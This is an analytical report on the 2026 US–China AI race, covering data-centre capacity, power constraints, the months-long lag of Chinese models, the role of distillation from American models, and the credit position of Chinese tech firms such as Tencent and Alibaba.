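Some Chinese capacity is also idle. Pan (2024) reported in *Tech war* that China had built or was building more than 250 data centres by June 2024, and that experts were already warning of a glut.

Developers across China announced over 500 new data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Some were companies with no experience of AI, including a textile firm and an MSG maker, according to Asia Financial's *Beijing And Its AI Billions* (September 2025). Subsidies attracted contractors who had little interest in running a data centre. Many sites were in the remote west and meant for training. When demand shifted to inference, customers wanted better chips, and wanted them closer to the big cities to shorten delays for users. A state-linked report found that only about 30% of China's AI computing capacity was in use in July 2025.

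In April 2026 Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk assumed that 10–30% of China's AI chips were working at any given moment. He based this judgement on conversations and counted chips in transit or not yet switched on as unused. For chips already running models, he assumed 40–70%.

More recent plans point to a shortage of good chips at the largest developers, even if older sites are still idle. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI's figures for the same chip at Horinger imply that they would provide about 78,000 H100e and draw about 280 MW, less than a third of the roughly one gigawatt planned for the site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* reports, citing a single unnamed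 source, that the developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips but has switched on just part of it.

Trivium China (2026) estimated that all of Inner Mongolia had about as much AI compute in May 2026 as Colossus 1. The region planned a more than tenfold expansion. The central government has repeatedly told local officials not to overbuild low-quality data centres, and Trivium China questioned whether the region's plans were compatible with those orders.

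The 30% figure is more than a year old and may be out of date. China can have unused capacity and a chip shortage at the same time, because a company that wants to serve a large new model has little use for an old chip or an empty rack in the far west. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the chip shortage to get worse as demand grows. Whatever the current rate of use, the 28 GW figure overstates the capacity that Chinese AI developers can use.

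### Power shortages in the United States

American companies can buy far more chips than Chinese ones but have more trouble getting electricity. Grid connections are slow, so some developers build their own gas-fired power plants. The owner of Colossus 2 put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI. The site had about 1.3 GW of its own generating capacity by mid-2026, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists no grid supply for it.

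Data-centre construction can be very fast. Colossus 2 had its first 239 MW running less than eight months after workers began clearing land, while Horinger's first building, with 42 MW, took 20 months. However, Colossus 2 had the advantage of starting with an existing building.

Few developers may be able to run data centres on their own gas power. Spencer and Singh calculate that such a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* reports that buyers now wait about five years for a turbine and two to three for a transformer, and that developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW. Gabbatiss (2026) reported in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing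 more’ in fossil-fuel power* that American investment in gas power still tripled in 2025, partly because turbines became more expensive.

Estimates of the shortage vary with the assumed demand. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 GW short of power by 2028, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. That is more than all the capacity the IEA expects the country to add by 2030, so the bank must assume much higher demand. Developers also propose many projects they never build, which can inflate such forecasts.

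China has far more room to expand its power supply. Heffernan says China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Its industrial electricity is about 30% cheaper, according to Bank of America analysts cited by The Daily Star, but that matters much less because electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of an American AI data centre in Epoch AI's model. A 30% discount would therefore save about 2% of the yearly cost. Chinese sites use more than twice as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, so their electricity still costs about 50–70% more for the same amount of compute.

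Spare power would matter more if Chinese companies could buy better chips. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so at the efficiency of the older American sites these chips would need about 3.7 GW of IT power, or roughly 5 GW with cooling. The IEA forecasts that China will add more than that each year, nearly 8 GW of data-centre capacity.

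## Whether the gap shows in the quality and use of AI models

By most estimates, American companies will spend four to eight times as much as Chinese ones on AI infrastructure in 2026, and their lead in chips is at least as large. Yet the best Chinese models are only about four to ten months behind the best American ones. This is largely because AI models improve so quickly that even a large advantage in compute is worth only about a year of progress. Chinese developers also make up part of that difference by learning from American models.

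### How far behind Chinese models are

A widely quoted figure for the gap between the best US and Chinese models is 2.7%. It comes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, CIW's summary of Stanford HAI's yearly survey, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with a score of 1,503, while the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464.

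The 2.7% gap means little as a percentage, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction about votes. Those predictions depend only on the difference in points. On a scale of this kind, a model that leads by d points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes, so a 39-point lead should win about 56%. The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those came from other tests, so the comparison can't show how far the gap has closed.

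Two models can differ more in ability than user votes suggest, because users often ask questions that both models answer well, and few users can check the answer to a hard one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model does quite a bit worse on some other tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, GPT-5 is almost six points ahead. In 2025 the best American models took more than four months to improve by that much.

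Most researchers therefore measure the gap in months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The result depends on the models compared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it four months later. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 still fell short of it in December, at 144.6. Each score also has a margin of error of roughly two to four points, so a gap measured from just two models can easily be off by months.

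Chinese models do better on tests whose questions are public. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that they were four to six months behind American models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese labs "teach to the test", perhaps without meaning to. An American government study in May 2026 found a gap similar to the one he found on private tests. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 and four to seven months behind by July 2026.

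| Measurement | Period | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Tveit Ihle, public tests | first half of 2026 | 4–6 |
| Tveit Ihle, private tests | first half of 2026 | 8–10 |
| UK AI Security Institute, open-weight models | mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| US and UK governments, cyber skills of Kimi K3, in Council on Foreign Relations | mid-2026 | about 6 |
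| Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5, in Tom's Hardware | autumn 2026 | 6–7 |

The true lag is probably near the upper end of these figures. Most of them use model release dates, and American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's average for this reason.

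In late November 2026 the gap in test scores looked unusually wide. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The American score was 38% higher, whereas in June the best American model led Zhipu's GLM 5.2 by only about 17%. The two percentages are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Nobody has published the November scores under the old method.

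The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the same index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released new models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In July, just after two strong Chinese releases, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record-low gap of 6%, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China looks close to parity in July data and far behind in November data, although its lag in months changed much less.

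### Why a large compute advantage is worth about a year

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to explain the lag by the difference in compute. It calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in compute should alone give a lead of about 13 months, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen with compute, according to Live Trading News. The observed lead was about 6.5 months. The Institute attributed the difference to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It estimated the effect partly from DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, and concluded that distillation erases about half of the lead that compute alone would give.

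Accounts of the estimate differ on what the 16-to-1 ratio compares. ChinaTalk says it compares the top American labs' compute with that of the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* describes it as a ratio of compute for training. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* treats it as the ratio between the two countries' total computing power, which can't be right. The Institute put the compute available to China in 2026 at 4.6 million H100e. Sixteen times that is about 74 million, but the whole world would have only about 60 million at the end of 2026 if its stock tripled again, as it did in 2025.

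If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth 3.25 months. At that rate, a sixfold advantage is worth about eight months and an eightfold advantage just under ten. Six times the spending would put China months rather than years behind because capability has not risen in proportion to spending. Each further step in capability has required several times more compute, and American labs have been taking those steps very quickly.

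The Institute's estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months also seems to assume that Chinese labs train models about as efficiently as American ones. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so a 16-fold advantage would amount to a two-year lead if capability depended on compute alone. The Institute's figure is much shorter, presumably because better training methods also let labs do more with the same chips each year, but those methods shorten the lag only for labs that have them.

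The estimate of the share that distillation explains is less certain, because it comes from subtracting one uncertain number from another. The table below uses the same 3.25 months per doubling and varies the compute ratio and the observed lag.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute (months) | Recovered if the lag is 6.5 months | Recovered if the lag is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 9.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
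| 10 times | 10.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 times | 21.6 | 15.1 | 12.6 |

With an eightfold US compute advantage and a nine-month lag, Chinese labs would have made up almost none of the delay expected from having less compute, leaving little for distillation to explain. Any time they did make up would also reflect stolen secrets, published research and their own inventions. ChinaTalk suspects that all the ways of learning from American labs are together worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. For example, Chinese labs can buy training data for much less months after American labs buy it at a premium. ChinaTalk also thinks the true lag is about nine months. Together, these estimates imply that Chinese labs would be more than 15 months behind without American help, but ChinaTalk's own summary puts that figure at 13–14 months.

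### How much distillation explains

Distillation saves the most computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from the ones that work. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A lab that trains its model on another model's solutions can skip much of the search. In one test, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics exam rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

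Chinese companies have done this on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its Claude models in five months. Epoch AI estimates that copying R1's reasoning into another model takes about 4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. This agrees with the Institute for Progress's figure of 6.5 months, which equals two doublings, or four times as many chips. Both relied on the R1 experiments, however, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be. In the experiments, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. A version with 32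 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 62.1% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. The smallest version scored 33.8%.

DeepSeek's experiments may overstate what distillation from American models can do, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and was training smaller models. A Chinese lab that copies Claude usually sees much less of the reasoning and wants a model of similar size. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models can do well on the tests their makers targeted and poorly elsewhere, which fits Tveit Ihle's finding about private tests.

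Several researchers think the effect of distillation is overstated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from leading models give a new model a very good start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, concluded that the campaigns Anthropic had reported probably had very mixed benefits. He also points out that labs still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese labs had made real innovations that American researchers recognise. Anthropic gives distillation far more weight, along with Chinese talent and loopholes in export controls, but it sells competing models and wants the government to tighten those controls.

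ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude would at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let it pull ahead. Other reports attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

New defences against distillation may soon give better evidence. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's measures have, by the company's early estimate, cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. It also reports that testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models fell from 54% to under 1%. Distillers still have ways round these defences. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and developers who use Claude to write software can still see each action it takes, such as editing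 a file or running a test.

If distillation provides half of China's catch-up and the defences against it keep working, the lag should grow towards a year during 2027. Tom's Hardware already suggests it could reach nine months. But the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same autumn, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any increase in the lag comes from less distillation and how much from less compute.

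### Whether spending is a good guide to capability

Comparisons of individual models provide some of the best evidence that spending is a poor guide to model quality. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took about 120 times as much computation to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, yet scored only 2.4 points higher on the index. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth as much training compute. The estimates for the two American models are speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for training compute and quality to be closely linked. Similarly, Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but a year later it had the top public model on Artificial Analysis's index.

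Knowledge of how to build AI models also spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several other labs released similar models within months. DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, may have taken about a tenth as much computation to train as o1. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, a small academic team came close to reproducing it.

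Epoch AI doubts that any of this can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Open publication helps both sides, since American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, and a richer lab can run more of them. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them from doing their own research. Richer labs can also attract researchers with higher pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

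Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, argued in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that China can have a model close to the best despite having less compute, because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models. He argued that the gap shows instead in China having fewer leading labs, fewer experiments and far less capacity to run models for users. Heim estimated that the US had roughly ten times as much total compute as China, and he expected this advantage to matter most once companies use AI for large amounts of ordinary work.

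Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they did not. In December, DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. This makes compute look more important to the quality of individual models than he thought.

Chinese researchers described a similar constraint at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He said OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research, while in China daily demand from users already took up most of the compute. Speakers put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

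Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, warned at the same event that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many models they had not released. He sounded more confident in June, when Elon Musk predicted that China would match the best models of the day by early 2027 and Tang replied that it wouldn't take that long. Both statements can be true, because a lab can match today's best model in six months and still be just as far behind the best model by then. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful in January and pointed to electric cars, where Chinese firms had come from behind to lead. He thought Chinese labs were very good at getting the most out of few chips but were unwilling to take risks on new approaches.

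### What one lab can use

National totals are a poor guide to any single lab's compute. The five American labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest was used to run smaller companies' models, generate images and choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each lab's compute from disclosed power capacity, company accounts and analysts' figures.

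| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google owned about three times as much compute as DeepMind used. About half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, and its search, video and advertising systems use part of the rest. The five labs together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips, or about 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving about a billion users.

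Epoch AI has no such figures for Chinese labs, and Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". Spending gives some indication. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million H100e across all Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI alone used about 60% as much.

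These figures help explain why the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 is so much higher than the national ratios. If the five American labs had 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts at the end of 2025, the Chinese labs together had about 380,000 H100e, or 14% of the Chinese total. The five American labs used over 40% of what the big American hyperscalers owned. Either the leading Chinese labs get a much smaller share of their country's compute, or the ratio covers only training and leaves out the chips that serve users. Lin's remark about daily demand suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

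The compute gap between labs could grow faster than the gap between countries. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world's total has tripled. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would double their share of the world's compute in two and a half years if those rates continued. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

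### Who uses the models

American models' share of downloads from sites such as Hugging Face fell from 60% to 16% in four years, according to The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026). But people can download only open-weight models, so this share leaves out the most popular American products, including ChatGPT and Claude. Chinese models also often top the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Epoch AI calls those rankings somewhat misleading, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter.

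Price explains much of Chinese models' success. A researcher in Jakarta told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Claude better but always choose the cheapest model. GLM 5.2 costs less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5. The size of China's open models also helps. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, while Google's open Gemma 4 has 31 billion, so a company that wants to run a large model on its own servers has few American choices.

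American AI companies have far more revenue and users than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many each week.

Open models let Chinese technology spread without Chinese chips, because a customer in Malaysia, for example, can run Kimi or DeepSeek on its own servers. But a developer that wants to charge for its service needs its own compute. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand nearly filled its servers, so the company stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

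## Credit analysis of whether Chinese companies can keep paying

Chinese companies are roughly doubling their spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, yet their models earn about a tenth as much as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moody's judged in August 2026 that the big companies in both countries could afford another one to two years of heavy spending. The Chinese companies' cash flows have worsened sharply since then.

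### How a credit analyst reads capital spending

A credit analyst first compares a company's capex with its operating cash flow. A company that spends half of that cash on capex still has money for dividends or debt repayments. If capex exceeds operating cash flow, the analyst looks at how much cash the company holds, how much it owes and what it would cost to raise new money.

Tencent's business brought in only 2.6 billion yuan of cash in the September quarter of 2026, according to am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍*. The company paid out 65.1 billion for capex, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion for leases, which left free cash flow of minus 69.1 billion. (Tencent subtracts content and lease payments as well as capex, so its measure is slightly stricter than the usual one.)

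Tencent still made a net profit of 63.6 billion yuan, but its operating cash flow was low because it had paid in advance for compute. Without those prepayments, free cash flow would have been positive, at 16.9 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. The prepayments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, up from about 51 billion in the June quarter. The table compares the quarter with the same one a year earlier, using the company's results from Tencent (2025).

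| Tencent, September quarter (bn yuan) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 192.9 | 207.3 |
| Capex | 13.0 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | 58.5 | −69.1 |
| Cash minus debt | 102.4 | −13.7 |

Tencent has now made these prepayments two quarters in a row, and they grew by two-thirds, which makes them harder to dismiss as a one-off. Including them, Tencent paid about 151 billion yuan for capex and compute in three months, 1.7 times the cash its business generated before the prepayments.

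Tencent's net debt of 13.7 billion yuan is still small. A year earlier, its stakes in listed companies were worth 801 billion yuan, and it could sell some of them. Its managers expect capex to stay near the current peak through 2027 and ease in 2028, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. If free cash flow also stayed at minus 69 billion yuan a quarter until the end of 2027, net debt would reach about 360 billion yuan, or roughly a year and a half of profit at the 2026 rate. Tencent is profitable enough that it could probably borrow that much, but it would be a far weaker borrower than in 2025.

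A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. The higher the share price relative to earnings, the less of those earnings they give up for each dollar raised. In autumn 2025, Alibaba's shares traded at less than 20 times expected yearly earnings and those of the four biggest American hyperscalers at an average of 27 times, according to Reuters' *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Raising $10 billion gives new shareholders a claim on $500 million of yearly earnings if the shares trade at 20 times earnings, and about $370 million if they trade at 27 times.

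Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of shares in August 2026 to pay for its AI plans. Its share price fell more than 8% when it announced the sale, Caixin reported. The sale raised about as much as Alibaba spent on capex in the June quarter.

### Moody's comparison of the two countries

Moody's August report has a fairly reassuring title, *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers* (2026). Moody's expected capex by China's leading technology companies to rise from $65 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider. It expected six American companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027.

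Caixin Global's machine-generated summary gives $140–165 billion as a range for both years, but $140 billion for 2026 and $165 billion for 2027 fits better with the sixfold difference that Moody's reported for 2026. On that reading, Chinese capex grows by 18% in 2027 and American capex by about 27%, so the ratio of American to Chinese capex rises from 5.6 to 6.1. In late November, Moody's raised its figures for American capex to more than $800 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

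Later company statements are consistent with Moody's Chinese forecast for 2027. If Tencent kept up its September-quarter pace all year, as its managers suggest, it would spend about $48 billion. If ByteDance also spent $70 billion, the highest figure reported for its 2026 plan, and Alibaba and Baidu kept up their latest quarterly pace, the four companies would spend about $155 billion.

Moody's expects the gap in computing capacity to widen, mainly because American companies spend so much more, but also because the chips and software available to Chinese companies are weaker. American companies can support more capital spending because their other businesses are larger and more profitable. They can also sell shares at higher prices and borrow from a much deeper bond market, as Caixin Global reported.

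The agency also considered China's lower building and running costs and support from regional governments, including faster approvals. At ChinaTalk's prices per gigawatt, $140 billion would buy as much electrical capacity in China as $204 billion would in America. Adjusting for this would lower the ratio of American to Chinese spending from 5.6 to 3.9. However, a Chinese site also provides less compute per dollar, so lower building costs narrow the gap in electrical capacity but not in compute.

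Moody's expected several companies in both countries to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and their debts to grow relative to their earnings. But it found that cash reserves on both sides could absorb 12 to 24 months of heavy spending without much harm to credit quality.

That finding relied partly on Chinese companies having more cash than debt, which was no longer true of Tencent by the end of September. The reserves could also run out before spending eases. Counted from August 2026, they would last until sometime between August 2027 and August 2028, and Tencent doesn't expect its capex to ease until 2028. In a Bloomberg scenario reported by World Journal, free cash flow stays negative for two to three years at Alibaba, Baidu and Kuaishou, which could be longer than the reserves last.

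It is unclear when AI products will earn enough to replace those reserves. In October 2026, the rating agency Fitch expected the economic return to be delayed. According to HK01, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that heavy use of AI products would lead first to revenue and then to profit, but that nobody knew when the profit would come.

### What Rhodium found about cash flow and revenue

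Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, September 2026) covers more companies than Moody's did: three hyperscalers (Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu), Huawei, the three state telecoms, the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and four data-centre operators. ByteDance is not one of the 13, but the spending total appears to include it, because Rhodium named ByteDance's capex plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026.

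Rhodium expects China to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, up 103%, which it estimates is 15–20% of the American level. It expects spending to grow another 39% in 2027, to about 1.3 trillion yuan ($193 billion). Moody's forecast is lower, probably partly because Rhodium includes telecom companies.

The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Without Tencent's prepayments, the first-half total would have been about plus 35 billion, still less than half the 2025 half-year average.

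In the September quarter, Alibaba and Tencent together had free cash flow of minus 104 billion yuan, more than six times the deficit all three companies had run up in the previous six months. Tencent's capex was also far above the 55.4 billion yuan analysts had expected, according to UDN's *騰訊自由現金流負3,000億 AI 建設大增侵蝕資金*. Tencent's prepayments still exceed the whole deficit since January, so the size of the full-year deficit depends on whether the company keeps making them.

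AI spending is only part of the reason cash flow has fallen, because the businesses that are supposed to pay for AI are also under pressure. Alibaba's free cash flow had already dropped by 71% in the December quarter of 2025, partly because of heavy spending on very fast deliveries, according to CIW's *Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu Q4 earnings reveal what AI ambition costs*. A price war with JD.com and Meituan helped cut the adjusted profit of Alibaba's e-commerce group by 44% in the year to March 2026. About 57% of the big cloud companies' 2025 revenue depended on Chinese consumers, according to Huxiu's account of the Rhodium study, and household spending has been slowing.

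AI models bring in little revenue to offset this. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) cites Rhodium's finding that revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of 2026 capex. All Chinese models combined earned about $10.7 billion a year. ByteDance earned $4 billion of that, Alibaba $2.4 billion and Zhipu $1.6 billion, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek earned $2.3 billion between them. The total is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

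The same calculation can be made for the United States, using only OpenAI and Anthropic for revenue.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 | $139bn | about $800bn |
| Yearly revenue from AI models | $10.7bn | $105bn |
| Revenue as a share of spending | 7.7% | 13% |

American companies earn about ten times as much from models as Chinese companies and spend almost six times as much, so their revenue covers about 1.7 times as large a share of their spending. According to UDN, Wright told the New York Times that the mismatch between revenue and capex is arguably worse in China than in America, and these figures support his view. But the mismatch is large in both countries.

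The 8% figure also overstates the problem, because it compares one year of revenue with equipment that will last several years. In Epoch AI's cost model, an American data centre costs about 22 cents a year for each dollar invested in it, including running costs. At that rate, the equipment and buildings bought in 2026 would cost Chinese companies about $31 billion a year, and model revenue would cover a third of that. But older equipment adds to the yearly cost, and revenue also has to pay for staff and research.

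Rhodium's revenue figures overstate AI earnings in one way and understate them in another. They are annualised, meaning they assume recent revenue continues for a full year. Zhipu's annualised revenue of $1.6 billion had grown twentyfold since January, so the company will earn far less than that in 2026. The figures also leave out money that AI earns indirectly. Tencent's advertising revenue grew by 22% in the June quarter, an increase of about 8 billion yuan, and the company attributed much of the growth to AI. Over a year, that increase would equal more than 40% of what all Chinese models earn.

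### Who lends and who invests

Chinese companies pay for AI mainly with their own cash, bank loans and share sales, while their American rivals rely much more on bonds. Borrowing is cheap in China. Tencent paid a median of 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans in 2025, while the five big American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on long-term bonds, according to Huxiu. Rates in different currencies aren't directly comparable, but high interest costs clearly aren't holding Chinese companies back.

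Rhodium says the companies prefer bank loans because loans require less disclosure than bonds and because banks like data centres as collateral. Each company also has its own reasons. ByteDance has no listed shares to sell, and in September it reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China. A former finance chief quoted by World Journal said Alibaba already had relatively high debts and might have had to pay more on new bonds. Tencent still had permission to issue more bonds, which could raise money without diluting its shareholders.

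Independent AI developers have fewer ways to raise money because they have little cash flow and few assets that a bank would accept as collateral. They depend on investors, who were very generous until the summer of 2026. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026. Investors valued Moonshot at about 50 times its yearly revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic.

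By November, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had fallen to roughly a tenth of their previous highs, according to City News Service. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen by 43% since late July. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had raised most of their 179 billion yuan before the decline or early in it, and would probably find it much harder to raise that much again. DeepSeek is also exposed because its parent company makes its money by trading Chinese shares. DeepSeek's founder has said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models", Stan reported.

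The state is more likely to rescue chipmakers than AI developers. Government funds and investment platforms have provided 47% of the equity invested in AI chip and server companies since 2023, and banks, mostly state-owned, have provided another 14%. Private investors provide most of the money for model developers. Rhodium expects the state to stay focused on chips even if its effort becomes more aggressive.

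Smaller data-centre owners may be the riskiest borrowers, and Moody's conclusion about large cash reserves doesn't apply to them. Huxiu, citing the government research institute CAICT, reports that 54.3% of new compute-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved finance leases. One Sichuan company borrowed to buy GPUs through sale and leaseback, selling its equipment to leasing firms for cash and renting it back. When it went bankrupt, 15 licensed leasing firms were directly affected. Leasing firms that repossess GPUs have to sell chips that lose value quickly and at a rate that is hard to predict.

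### Whether small budgets reinforce themselves

Some analysts fear that small budgets lead Chinese companies to make weaker products, which earn less revenue and leave even less to spend. Reuters made much of this argument in autumn 2025. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, and China accounted for only a tenth of global cloud sales. Fierce competition drove prices down, and Alibaba cut the price of one Qwen model by 97%. Companies also had to buy more chips to get the same result, because the chips were weaker. Low profits kept share prices down, which made it more expensive to raise money.

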